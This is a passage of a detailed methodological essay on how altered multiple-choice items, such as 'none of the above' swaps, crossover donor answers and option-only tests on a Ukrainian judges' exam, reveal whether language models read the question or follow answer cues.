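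relative drop = (A − N) / A

chance-corrected drop = (A − N) / (A − 1/k)

The last of these is the share of its above-chance score that the model lost. The measures can disagree widely, as they do for two models in the English MMLU test.

| Model | Before → after | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% → 65% | 24 points | 27.0% | 37.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% → 29% | 11 points | 27.5% | 73.3% |

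Llama-2 looks much more robust than o3-mini by the absolute drop, and the two are almost equal by the relative drop. o3-mini does far better by the chance-corrected drop, because Llama-2 started only 15 points above chance and lost 11 of them. Sánchez Salido and colleagues rank models by relative drop, which puts Llama-2 third out of 16 even though its new score is barely better than guessing.

After this swap, correcting for chance can give a drop of more than 100%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's is 139%, because its new score is below chance. The correction also assumes that a model with no knowledge would pick "none" as often as any other option. It is safest to give both raw scores and say how the drop was calculated. Bedi and colleagues, for example, describe their absolute drops as relative. The relative drops range from 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1 to 47% for Llama 3.3.

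### Does a drop show memorisation?

Sánchez Salido and colleagues offer two comparisons as evidence of memorisation. In the first, the average relative drop in the original languages was 56.9% on MMLU, which is public, and 49.8% on UNED-Access, which is private. They suggest that the drop was larger on MMLU because models had seen it in training and could no longer rely on memory.

The results on the private dataset count more against this explanation than for it. If the models had never seen its questions, they had no memorised answers to rely on, yet they still lost half their score on average. Memorised test items could then explain at most about 7 of the 57 points lost on MMLU, and only if the two datasets were otherwise alike, but they differ in subjects, difficulty and sometimes the number of options.

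The second comparison is between original and translated questions. A model is more likely to have seen the original wording, so memorisation should produce larger drops there. The paper's abstract reports larger drops on the originals, but its averages show slightly larger drops on the translations. On MMLU the drop was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On UNED-Access it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. The individual MMLU results were evenly split, with eight models dropping more in English and eight in Spanish. The models did score higher on the original English MMLU than on the translation, but that may be because they are better at English.

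A model can pass this swap from memory, as it can with donor distractors. If it has memorized that the answer is Tokyo, it can choose "none" because Tokyo is missing. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of where the original answers came from, and it can have at least three other causes.

### Reluctance to choose "none"

A model that scores 9%, far below chance, must be avoiding the correct option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned that "none" is usually wrong. The lowest scores in their study are therefore evidence that those models habitually avoid the phrase "none of the other answers".

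Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU items that seemed suitable for a "none" option. The average score fell from 73.8% on the original items to 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, but only to 67.4% when it replaced a wrong one.

The exact wording of the replacement option also matters. Llama 8B scored 32% when the correct option read "None of the above" and 13% when it read "Answer not found". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing and the questions were identical, so memory of the questions cannot explain the gap.

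Tam and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on items with a "none" option. On items where "none" was correct, a version trained on ordinary items scored 28.5%, and the version trained with "none" scored 57.7%. On ordinary questions the two versions scored almost the same, 63.2% and 63.6%. The model seems to have already had the knowledge needed to answer many of the changed items. But part of the gain came only from choosing "none" more often, because the score fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on items where "none" was a distractor.

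### Ruling out every option

The swap also makes the task harder, because picking the most plausible option is no longer enough.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, used only items that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options, which excludes most lucky guesses. When "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, GPT-4o got 60% of its MMLU items right and Llama 3 70B got 23%. They then asked the model about each option separately, as a yes-or-no question. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the correct answers but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones.

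Wang and colleagues conclude that a model may choose the least incorrect option without identifying the others as wrong. Such a model will fail this swap even if it reads the question carefully and has memorised nothing. Their result also explains how a model can answer the original items so consistently, since the correct answer may be the best of several options it treats as acceptable.

People find these items harder too. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score was 61% on ordinary items and 42% when "none of the above" was correct. That is a relative drop of about a third, slightly more than o3-mini's on the English MMLU. The students and the models answered different questions, so these figures don't rank one against the other, but they show that a drop of this size can occur without memorisation of a benchmark.

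The loss also depends heavily on the subject. Across the 28 models, it averaged 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. In mathematics, a model can work out the answer first and then find that it is not among the options. In business ethics, it usually has to compare the options, and one of those left will always be the best.

### Items with another defensible answer

Sometimes "none of the other answers" is not really correct. One MMLU item asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", and one of the wrong options is "an embryo". Once "a fetus" is removed, "an embryo" is a reasonable answer, and marking it wrong penalises the model for a fault in the item.

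Such items may be common. Bedi and colleagues' clinician approved only 68 of 100. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen MMLU and found the swap suitable for an average of 73% of the items in science and technical subjects and 50% in the social sciences. Their screening was rough, since it agreed with human judgement on only 72% of a sample. Sánchez Salido and colleagues screened only for phrases such as "all of the above", so their MMLU set probably contains many doubtful items.

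Bad items cannot explain the whole drop, because Llama 3.3 still lost 38 points on the clinician's 68 items, even though it could reason step by step. Reluctance and the difficulty of elimination seem to me the more likely causes of most of that loss. Memorisation may also contribute, but neither study separates its effect from theirs.

### Replacing a random option

In both studies, a model that always chose "none" would score 100% after the swap without reading the questions. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) avoids this by replacing a randomly chosen option with "None of the above". With k options, this replaces the key in only 1/k of the changed items. In the rest, it replaces a distractor, and the original key stays correct.

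When "none of the other answers" replaces a random one of four options, always choosing it scores 25%. A model that knows every answer but never chooses "none" would score 75% under this design, compared with 0% if the phrase always replaced the correct answer.

Elhady and colleagues also trained a classifier to find questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers, and left those questions, about 20% of MMLU, unchanged. The average score of 18 open models fell from 70.8% to 58.5%, with drops of 7 to 20 points. Qwen2.5-7B lost the most, 19.7 points, while a Qwen model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost 7.3.

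These drops are smaller than the earlier ones, but most of the items kept their correct answer. If every item had four options and the entire average loss came from the quarter of items that no longer had a correct answer, the models would have lost about 49 points on those items.

### What newer models do

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 68 medical items on newer ones. In other tests with a "none" option, some recent models seem to handle it much better, though not in every setting.

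In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about long passages. Each question had three possible answers and a fourth option, "None of these answers is correct", and the prompt explained when to choose it. When none of the three answers was correct, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose one of them in 10% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 52%. Gemini 3.8 Flash also chose "none" in 18% of cases when a correct answer was listed, so its high score on the questions without one partly reflects a readiness to choose "none".

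*DialToM* (2026), a benchmark on predicting how conversations will continue, shows a clearer improvement. When "none" was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 53% to 76% of items, depending on the type of conversation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 93% to 99%. When another option was correct, the older model never chose "none" and the newer one did in at most 4% of items, so the newer model was better at telling the two kinds of item apart.

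Models can still be reluctant to choose "None of the above". *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes 70 cases, 18 of which have no correct diagnosis among the listed options. With "None of the above" added to every case, GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of the 18 and in none of the other 52. GPT-6 Sol never chose it in the 18, although with moderate reasoning it got 43 of the other 52 right. With only 18 cases, Sol's true rate of choosing it when no listed diagnosis is correct could still be up to about 18%.

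A model called Laya chose "None of the above" in 9 of the 18 cases where that was the correct answer, more than any other model. It also chose it in 32 of the 52 cases where a correct diagnosis was listed. If "None of the above" had been correct in every case, Laya would have looked like the best model in the test. A tester needs both kinds of case to see that Laya was choosing the phrase whether or not it was correct.

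### No valid option left

A tester can also delete the correct answer without replacing it and let the model decline to answer. Kim and Jung (2026) did this in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* with the ten-option mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. The model could pick one of the nine remaining options or write "ABSTAIN". In the prompt, they told the model that it would get 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and that it should abstain if no choice was correct.

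They first checked the items for other defensible answers. In one, the key was 1:04 and another option was 15:60, which is the same ratio. They removed 72 such items and 47 with incorrect labels, leaving 1,118. They also looked at the items each model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test, to separate ignorance from failure to abstain.

| Model | Original accuracy | Abstained after the key was gone | Chose a wrong option on items it had reliably solved |
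|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 85.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

Most of the models usually abstained, but all of them sometimes chose an option they had rejected when the right answer was available. Bad items explain some of these choices in the full set, where GPT-5 abstained 82.5% of the time, about six points less than after the 119 bad items were removed.

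The size of the penalty made little difference. If p is the chance that an option is correct and c is the penalty, answering pays when 4p > c(1 − p), or

p > c / (4 + c)

For the tested penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, the thresholds are 11%, 20% and 33%, respectively. A model that accounts for its uncertainty and the penalty should therefore abstain more often as the penalty grows. On the items it had reliably solved, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time at those penalties.

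The prompt's instructions mattered more. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the items it had reliably solved, and on 9.1% when the prompt told it to abstain if no choice was correct.

Abstaining was also much less common outside mathematics. Kim and Jung gave GPT-5-mini 340 four-option MMLU questions from several subjects, and it chose a wrong option on 42% of those it had reliably solved. The MMLU and mathematics sets differ in more than subject, but the result fits the difference Tam and colleagues found between mathematics and business ethics.

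How the prompt offers "none" as an answer can greatly change the result. Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct answers from the same questions in two formats. Qwen3-8B chose a wrong option in 98% of cases when only the instructions mentioned "none", and in 46% when "none" was one of the listed options. A score on a test like this is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

### A donor answer in the key's slot

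All these swaps let the model answer that none of the other options is correct. A different test would replace the key with a donor answer, keep the distractors and leave out any "none of the other answers" option. Based on the expected scores, a model that relies on cues should pick the donor answer, while one that uses the question should avoid it. The literature on replacing keys does not seem to include this exact swap.

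Eltahir and colleagues' main experiment comes closest. They took five questions about the same passage, put all 20 options in one list and asked the model to match each question with an answer, using each option at most once. In one version, they deleted the correct answers to two of the questions. The distractors for those two questions stayed in the list, as did the correct answers to the other three, which could act as donors. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 17% of the questions whose correct answer was missing, and Qwen3-8B answered nearly all of them. These figures count donors and distractors together, so they do not show which the models chose more often.

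In the version with all five keys, between 82% and 97% of a model's choices came from the four options written for the question, against 20% by chance. The least accurate model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 47% of the questions right, so at least 35 of its 53 percentage points of error came from choosing the question's own distractors. That is about two-thirds of its errors, compared with 16% if it had chosen at random among the wrong options. When the models made a mistake, they mostly chose something that fitted the question over the correct answer to another one. They may have needed only to match the topic, because a distractor usually mentions the same people or events as its question.

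## Correct answers exchanged between questions: the crossover test

A tester can also keep the correct answer and replace a wrong one with a donor answer, so that each option is the right answer to some question. Huang, Ren and Zhu (2023), in *Combating Short Circuit Behavior in Natural Language Reasoning*, turned this swap into a test they called crossover, after the way chromosomes exchange segments. They wanted to know whether a model was "short-circuiting", or choosing an option without considering the stem. They could not learn this from an option-only test, which hides the stem.

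### How the test works

The crossover test takes an item that the model got right and replaces the distractor with the key from another item. In COPA, a benchmark on everyday causes and effects, one stem is "The man hurt his back." The key is "He stayed in bed for several days" and the distractor is "He went to see a psychiatrist." Another COPA item asks why a woman hummed to herself, and its key is "She was in a good mood." A crossover version of the first item could use that key as its distractor. The model passes if it still picks "He stayed in bed for several days." If it switches to "She was in a good mood," Huang and colleagues count the original answer as a short circuit.

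They expected the new item to be easier than the old one for a model that reads the question, since a good mood has nothing to do with a hurt back. It should be harder for a model that relies on cues, because both options now look like correct answers.

Huang and colleagues considered other ways to write a new false option, such as negating the key or changing a person's name. These edits produce an option that closely resembles the key. The team ruled out edits that break the grammar, because a model can reject an ungrammatical option without reading the stem.

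### The scores

The experiments used the base versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, three language models from 2018 and 2019, fine-tuned (trained further) on four datasets. COPA has 500 test items, ROC has 1,871 and ARCT has 444, all with two options each. ROC asks for the right ending to a four-sentence story, and ARCT asks which assumption connects a reason to a claim. ReClor has 500 items on the logic of short passages, with four options each.

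The crossover scores cover only the items that each model got right before the swap. BERT, for example, answered 310 of the 500 COPA items correctly and kept 213 of those answers after the swap, for a score of 68.7%.

To judge such a score, it helps to know what an imperfect question reader would get. RoBERTa scored 78.8% on ARCT. Suppose it knew some of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest. It would then have known 57.7% and guessed another 21.2% correctly. After the swap it would keep all the known answers and half the lucky ones, or 68.3 out of every 78.8, which is 87%. In general, for two options and an original accuracy of A,

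expected crossover score = (3A − 1) / (2A)

The last column of the table gives this figure. For ReClor, it is based on the assumption that four options remain after the swap and that the model guesses among them.

| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy | Crossover score | Expected if the model reads and guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | BERT | 86.6% | 90.8% | 92% |
| ROC | XLNet | 90.8% | 83.3% | 95% |
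| ROC | RoBERTa | 92.7% | 88.8% | 96% |
| COPA | BERT | 62.0% | 68.7% | 69% |
| COPA | XLNet | 61.4% | 60.3% | 69% |
| COPA | RoBERTa | 76.4% | 78.0% | 85% |
| ARCT | BERT | 64.0% | 78.5% | 72% |
| ARCT | XLNet | 75.5% | 59.1% | 84% |
| ARCT | RoBERTa | 78.8% | 60.3% | 87% |
| ReClor | BERT | 45.6% | 50.9% | 70% |
| ReClor | XLNet | 56.0% | 62.9% | 80% |
| ReClor | RoBERTa | 51.0% | 70.2% | 76% |

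Because the items are selected, the scores also need a baseline other than chance. With two options, a model that ignores the stem would keep two thirds of its correct answers if it had arbitrary preferences among answers, and half if it had a perfect cue. Passing the test on a single item is therefore weak evidence that the model read the stem, although Huang and colleagues take it as a sign that there was no short circuit.

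The ROC scores are well above two thirds. Even if two thirds of the answers that ignored the stem survived, about 72% of BERT's correct answers would still have depended on the stem, as would 66% of RoBERTa's and 50% of XLNet's. ROC does contain cues, because right and wrong endings differ in style. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017), a classifier that ignored the story used these differences to choose the right ending 72.4% of the time. The three models evidently relied on more than style.

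XLNet's 60.3% on COPA is compatible with ignoring the stem, but XLNet had scored only 61.4% on the original items, so there was little success to explain. RoBERTa also scored 60.3% on ARCT, after getting 78.8% of the original items right. A model that had reached that accuracy by reading the stem should have kept about 87% of its correct answers. I think RoBERTa's and XLNet's results on ARCT are the study's best evidence of short-circuiting. ARCT has well-known cue words, such as "not", that could explain these results.

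BERT's 68.7% on COPA is consistent with both accounts. A model that ignores the stem would be expected to score two thirds, and one that reads it but knows only a quarter of the answers would be expected to score 69%.

The two-thirds baseline assumes that the donors come from the whole test set, which is the natural reading of the procedure. If they came only from items the model had answered correctly, the model would also have chosen each donor over its original distractor. A model with arbitrary preferences would then keep half its answers, and 60% would be slightly better than that.

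Huang and colleagues could have avoided the problem by reporting the swap on every item, with a baseline of 50%. They did make a crossover version of every test item for a separate set of "stress tests", but the main results combine these with nine other kinds of edit in one score.

### How many options changed in ReClor?

The description of the swap mentions a single false choice, and ReClor items have three. Huang and colleagues do not explain whether they replaced one of them or all three, and the baseline depends on it. With k original options and m donors, the two-thirds baseline generalises to

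P(right after the swap | right before) = k / (k + m)

This gives 80% for one donor and 57% for three. All three ReClor scores are low compared with 80%, but only BERT's is low compared with 57%. Cutting the item down to the key and one donor would also give 80%, but that seems unlikely because BERT scored 33.9% on the ReClor stress tests, and guessing between two options would have given about 50%.

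All three models also score below the values in the last column of the table, which would be even higher if only two options remained. The models therefore lost more correct answers than lucky guessing alone would explain, but the scores can't show how many answers the models chose while ignoring the stem.

### Choosing a test by majority vote

Huang and colleagues chose crossover after comparing nine tests. Six edited the options, one hid the stem, and two used attention weights, the numbers that set how much a model draws on one word when it processes another. In one attention test, people judged from a map of the weights whether the key had strong links to the stem. The other applied a rule based on whether the weights passed certain thresholds.

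For each model, they took 30 ROC items it had answered correctly and recorded each test's verdict as 1 or 0. They then calculated the distance between each test's 30 verdicts and the majority vote of all nine tests. They kept crossover and the automatic attention test because these came closest on average.

Because verdicts are coded as 1 or 0, the square of this distance is the number of items on which a test's verdict differed from the majority verdict. For the crossover test, that was seven or eight of the 30 items, depending on the model. For the option-only test, it was 14 to 16, about as many as expected from coin flips.

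This is a weak validation, because nobody knew the right verdict for any item and each test's own verdict counted toward the majority it was compared with. If the verdicts of all nine tests had been decided by coin toss, each test would have matched the majority on about 19 of the 30 items on average. The crossover test matched it on 22 or 23.

The comparison also favoured tests that apply to every item, such as crossover, because Huang and colleagues assigned random verdicts where a test did not apply. Removing a negation, for instance, produced only 94 cases from the 1,871 ROC items, so most of that test's verdicts were probably random. The two attention tests had a further advantage, since Huang and colleagues had tuned the thresholds of one to match people's judgements of attention maps.

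The two tests often give conflicting results. On ROC, XLNet passed the attention test on 28% of items and crossover on 83%. On ARCT, RoBERTa passed the attention test on 99% and crossover on 60%. I think crossover is the better guide because it measures what the model chooses. The attention test covers only the last layer, and information from the stem may have reached the options in an earlier one. Huang and colleagues present both as indirect tests that cannot prove a short circuit.

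### Training on crossover items

They then added crossover items to the training data, hoping that models would learn to use the stem when both options looked like keys. After this training, all twelve combinations of model and dataset scored between 92% and 99% on the crossover test. Accuracy on the original items rose in six combinations and fell in the other six.

| Model and dataset | Crossover score, before → after training | Original accuracy, before → after training |
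|---|---|---|
| XLNet, ROC | 83.3% → 98.8% | 90.8% → 89.5% |
| BERT, COPA | 68.7% → 97.3% | 62.0% → 72.8% |
| RoBERTa, ARCT | 60.3% → 92.8% | 78.8% → 77.9% |
| BERT, ReClor | 50.9% → 96.2% | 45.6% → 47.0% |

The largest gain on original items was BERT's 10.8 points on COPA. Some of that gain may have come simply from more data, since COPA has only 500 training items. Adding paraphrases, made by translating the items into another language and back, raised the score by 6.6 points.

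Scores on the stress tests rose too, by nearly 14 points for BERT on ReClor. But crossover items make up 18% of those tests. If BERT improved as much on all the crossover items as it did on the selected ones, that improvement would account for about eight of the 14 points.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to consider the stem. The models' scores support this in a narrow sense, because a model that ignores the stem cannot reliably tell one key from another. It is less clear what the models learned to look for.

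### Topic matching

A model can pass the crossover test by choosing whichever option shares a topic with the stem. In one ROC story, Sarah is home alone, turns on the television and finds a reality show. The key is "Sarah then happily watched the show." A donor from another story might be "They called the police to come to my house." The name Sarah and the word "show" are enough to pick the key over this donor. They help little with the original distractor, "Sarah could not find anything to watch", which also names Sarah and is about watching television.

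In the COPA example, even the pronoun reveals the answer, because the man who hurt his back matches "he" and the donor begins with "she".

Topic matching would explain why crossover scores rose so much after the training while original accuracy barely moved. On ReClor, BERT still got fewer than half of the original items right, yet it kept 96% of its correct answers when the distractors came from other passages. On ARCT, RoBERTa's crossover score rose by 32 points while its original accuracy fell by one point. If it had learned to follow the arguments better, it should also have improved on the original items. Still, these results don't prove that the models only matched topics.

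BERT was trained on a similar task before fine-tuning. *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models* (2020) describes this task, in which BERT judged whether two pieces of text came from the same source. Half the time, the second piece was chosen at random from elsewhere. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022) points out that the task mixes topic with coherence (whether one piece follows sensibly from the other) and that topic is easier to learn. *ALBERT* (2019), which introduced a later version of BERT, replaced the task with judging the order of two consecutive pieces and found this harder to learn.

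XLNet and RoBERTa did not have this part of the training. If it taught BERT to match topics, BERT should have a high crossover score relative to its original accuracy. On ROC and ARCT, BERT had the lowest original accuracy of the three models and the highest crossover score. On COPA, it came closest to the score expected of a reader that guesses the rest. ReClor is an exception. BERT did worst there, perhaps because the passages are longer and harder. The three models also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

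One way to prevent topic matching is to keep both options and rewrite the stem. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) introduced Balanced COPA, which adds a mirrored copy of each of the 500 training items. In the mirrored copy of the humming item, the woman trembles, and the correct cause is "She was nervous" instead of "She was in a good mood." Both options fit a stem about a woman's behaviour, and each is correct once, so a model can't answer both items correctly from the topic or the options' wording alone.

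To measure the effect, the researchers split the COPA test set into 190 easy items, which a model trained on the options alone had answered correctly in all three runs, and 310 hard ones. They used the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

| Model | Training data | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | COPA | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT-large | Balanced COPA | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | COPA | 91.6% | 85.3% |
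| RoBERTa-large | Balanced COPA | 88.9% | 89.0% |

After ordinary training, BERT did 12 points better on the easy items, which suggests that it was following cues. When the mirrored items were added to the training data, the gap nearly disappeared. Balanced COPA is twice the size of the original training set, so the gain on the hard items may come partly from the extra data. When the researchers trained BERT on only half of it, BERT scored 76.8% on the easy items and 72.8% on the hard ones. That gap of 4 points was smaller than the original 12 mainly because BERT did worse on the easy items.

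The mirrored items also took more work. Five people wrote the new stems by hand, whereas a program can generate any number of crossover items.

### Large language models

Researchers have since used donor answers with large language models, but mostly for other purposes. The contamination study by Yao and colleagues is similar to the crossover test. Topic matching probably contributed to the rise in ordinary models' scores in that study, because the donors came from anywhere in the same benchmark.

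In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) turned benchmarks with written answers into multiple-choice tests, using donors as the wrong options. These tests take less computation than having a model write out every answer, so developers can use them to follow its progress during training. For a question from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA about the first European country to abolish capital punishment, the key was Norway and the donors were "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6". Hangya and colleagues worried that a model could reject such options as irrelevant without knowing the answer, so they also had a Llama model write plausible distractors, which for this question were Germany, Italy and Poland.

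Hangya and colleagues then compared the two versions on eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, at several stages of training. On TriviaQA, the average correlation with the written-answer scores was 0.86 with donors and 0.87 with plausible distractors. Across the benchmarks, donors tracked progress better for the smaller models, while plausible distractors were slightly better for the larger ones. They suggest that weaker models often give unrelated answers, so random options can still mislead them. If so, crossover will be too easy for a strong model, and we will learn little from it about how the model handles ordinary distractors. They drew the donors only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

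For SQuAD, a reading benchmark, the donors came from other questions about the same passage, which makes topic matching harder. The correlation was also 0.87 there, but it measures how well the test tracks progress, and a model that relies on cues could still produce a high correlation.

Balepur and Rudinger rejected random pairing for their own test because the options would often be implausible. One of their questions asks for the most diverse and abundant group of organisms on Earth, with "prokaryotic cells" as the key. Random pairing produced "mild heating process" as the alternative. Their method, which matched keys to existing distractors, produced "coelenterates", a group of animals that includes jellyfish. Three doctoral students compared 50 such pairs of distractors, and all three found the matched ones significantly more plausible.

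Balepur and Rudinger's 820 questions are therefore a stricter form of crossover, in which both options are keys and both suit the question. They used every question in the set, whether or not a model had got the original right, so the baseline stays at 50%. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends such pairs for checking that models attend to the question, and suggests that future work test automatic ways to build them. But matched pairs are hard to find. Balepur and Rudinger searched 7,611 questions to get their 820, and 662 of the 820 came from two of the six datasets.

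## Real legal answers as distractors in a Ukrainian judges' exam

In the crossover test, a model can often reject a donor answer because it is off topic. A large exam on one subject has better donors because many of its correct answers concern the same branch of law and read alike. Volodymyr Ovcharov made such a swap in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, mainly to test whether it would stop models from answering when the question was hidden.

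The exam is a question bank for candidates to Ukraine's appellate courts. The country's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges published it with official answers in July 2024, and Ovcharov turned it into a benchmark called UA-JudgeExam. Its 11,990 four-option items cover general legal knowledge and administrative, commercial, criminal and civil law.

### Recognising wrong law

One item asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The options are:

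- A: exercise property rights in protected intellectual work
- B: dispose of a bank deposit made in their own name
- C: perform minor everyday transactions
- D: perform various everyday transactions

The correct answer is C. Ukraine's Civil Code allows children under 14 to make minor everyday transactions, and Notaries of Europe's account of Ukrainian law also gives this rule. Option D replaces "minor" with "various", which is not legal language. Option A is wrong because the code gives children personal rights in their creative work, not property rights. Someone who knows the code can therefore reject A and D without seeing the question. Ovcharov presents the whole item as solvable from knowledge of the code but identifies no such error in B, so a reader might still have to choose between B and C.

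Ovcharov ran the option-only test on the whole bank with Claude Haiku 4.5, showing each item's options in eight random orders. Haiku averaged 38.3%. It chose the correct answer all eight times on 1,419 items, while random guessing would be expected to do so on fewer than one. It never chose the correct answer on 29% of the items, so the cues are concentrated in part of the bank.

Length explains little of this. Always choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, and choosing the one with the most words scores 30.1%. The examiners may instead have copied the keys from statutes and made up the distractors. To test this, Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of every option, and found matches for 58% of the keys and 44% of the distractors.

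Answering only when the search found exactly one of the four options got 12.8% of the bank right. Ovcharov describes this as below chance, but the figure counts unanswered items as wrong. The search gave an answer on about a fifth of the items and was right on 65% of those. Random guesses on the rest would bring the total to about 33%, so copied wording is a modest cue. The models don't seem to have relied on it. In a pilot sample, Haiku did somewhat better on items with copied keys and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat worse, both within the margin of error.

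Ovcharov concludes that the models were judging which option sounded most like real law. No lawyers took the option-only test, so it is unclear whether a person who knows Ukrainian law would do as well.

### The swap

If a model can recognise the distractors as wrong law, distractors that state real law might make the correct answer harder to pick out. Ovcharov therefore replaced each item's three distractors with matched correct answers from other items in the same specialisation, and moved the original correct answer to a new random position. Sonnet 4.6 then answered 197 items in both the original and the changed versions.

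| Sonnet 4.6 | Original distractors | Donor distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Question hidden | 38.6% (95% interval 32.1–45.5%) | 16.8% (12.2–22.6%) |
| Question visible | 79.2% | 74.6% |

With the question visible, Sonnet's scores give a question-reading share of 66% and a cue-following share of 6% under the formulas for donor distractors. Sonnet could find the key from the options alone far more often than chance, but when it could see the question, it seems to have relied on the original distractors for few of its answers. This fits Srikanth and Rudinger's finding that a model may use the context even when it could answer without it.

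The estimate is rough because the fall from 79.2% to 74.6% is only nine items. If the two scores were independent, the margin of error on the fall would be about 8 points, so the cue-following share could be anywhere from zero to about 17%. The donor answers may also have made some items easier, or given others a second correct answer, which Ovcharov does not report checking for.

### Why a score below chance is informative

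If the donors had looked exactly like the keys, Sonnet should have scored about 25% with the question hidden. It got 33 of the 197 items right (17%), and random guessing would score that low less than 1% of the time. Sonnet strongly favors the last slot, but the keys were in random slots, and an unlucky arrangement would probably have lowered its score by less than two points.

Psychologists use similar reasoning to detect people who fake memory loss. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues describe a test in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (2019) that offers two answers to each question about an event. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half of them right. Someone who is faking tends to avoid the correct answers, which requires knowing them, and can score well below half. In laboratory studies, this test caught 40% to 60% of people who were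 faking and cleared about 95% of those who were not. Investigators use it on suspects who deny knowing the details of a crime, as *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment* explains.

Sonnet's low score, which did not come from hiding anything, suggests that something in the options set the key apart from the donors and led Sonnet to choose a donor.

Ovcharov argues that the new items are "as exploitable" as the old ones, because someone could simply invert the model's choices. This would be true with two options, where doing the opposite of a model that scores 16.8% would score 83.2%. With four options, avoiding Sonnet's choice still leaves three to choose from, and a random pick among them scores

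(1 − 0.168) / 3 = 0.277, or 27.7%.

This is barely above chance and well below the original 38.6%. Someone who knew the cue could do better by using it directly, but Ovcharov does not report a score for that strategy.

### How the choice of donors creates a cue

The cue depends on how the tester picks the donors. When Ovcharov chose them for their similarity to the question, the three distractors also resembled one another, and the key became the odd one out. Suppose the question about children under 14 were given three donors about guardians. With the question hidden, the list would seem to be about guardians, and "perform minor everyday transactions" would look out of place. A model that tends to pick options similar to the others would choose a donor.

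Ovcharov also tried choosing donors for their similarity to the key, and this reversed the cue, probably because each donor then has more in common with the key than with the other donors. That makes the key the most typical option, so a model that picks the best-fitting option will choose it. Ovcharov gives no scores for this version, but reports that none of the rules tried brought the model to chance.

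One way to guarantee a chance score would be to find four items with similar keys and give all four questions those keys as options, in the same order. A model that ignores the question and answers consistently would pick the same option each time and get exactly one of the four right. Balepur and Rudinger's question pairs work this way with two options. Ovcharov instead chose donors separately for each item, so one key could serve as a distractor for another without the reverse being true, and such a model's score could differ from 25%. Suitable groups of four would be hard to find, because each key would have to be wrong for the other three questions, but a bank of nearly 12,000 items would be a good place to look.

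Having a model write new distractors did not solve the problem either. Ovcharov had Sonnet write them and a second model check that they were wrong. On 113 items, Sonnet's option-only score was 27.4% with the original distractors and 38.1% with its own. The intervals overlap, so the increase may be due to chance, but a tester can avoid the risk by not letting a model write the options for its own test. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* also found that making the wrong options harder does not reliably stop models from exploiting them.

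### Filtering the items and correcting for position habit

A benchmark builder could instead remove the items that a model can answer without the question. Ovcharov dropped every item on which Haiku chose the key in at least five of the eight orders, along with a few that had too many unreadable replies. This left 8,128 items. Haiku's option-only score fell to 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of the remaining items correctly with the question hidden. The experiment covers only one exam and one filtering model, but it shows that a filter built with one model can leave in items that a stronger model can answer without the question.

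A model that favors one answer position can also score above 25% here, because the correct answer is A in 29.0% of the remaining questions and D in only 22.3%. Ovcharov therefore calculated the score each model would get from its position preference alone and subtracted that from its actual score. This leaves only half a point for Llama 3.1 8B, which almost always chose A.

| Model | Score with the question hidden | Expected from position habit | Excess in points |
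|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Haiku's negative excess comes from the filter, which kept the items on which it tended to prefer a distractor.

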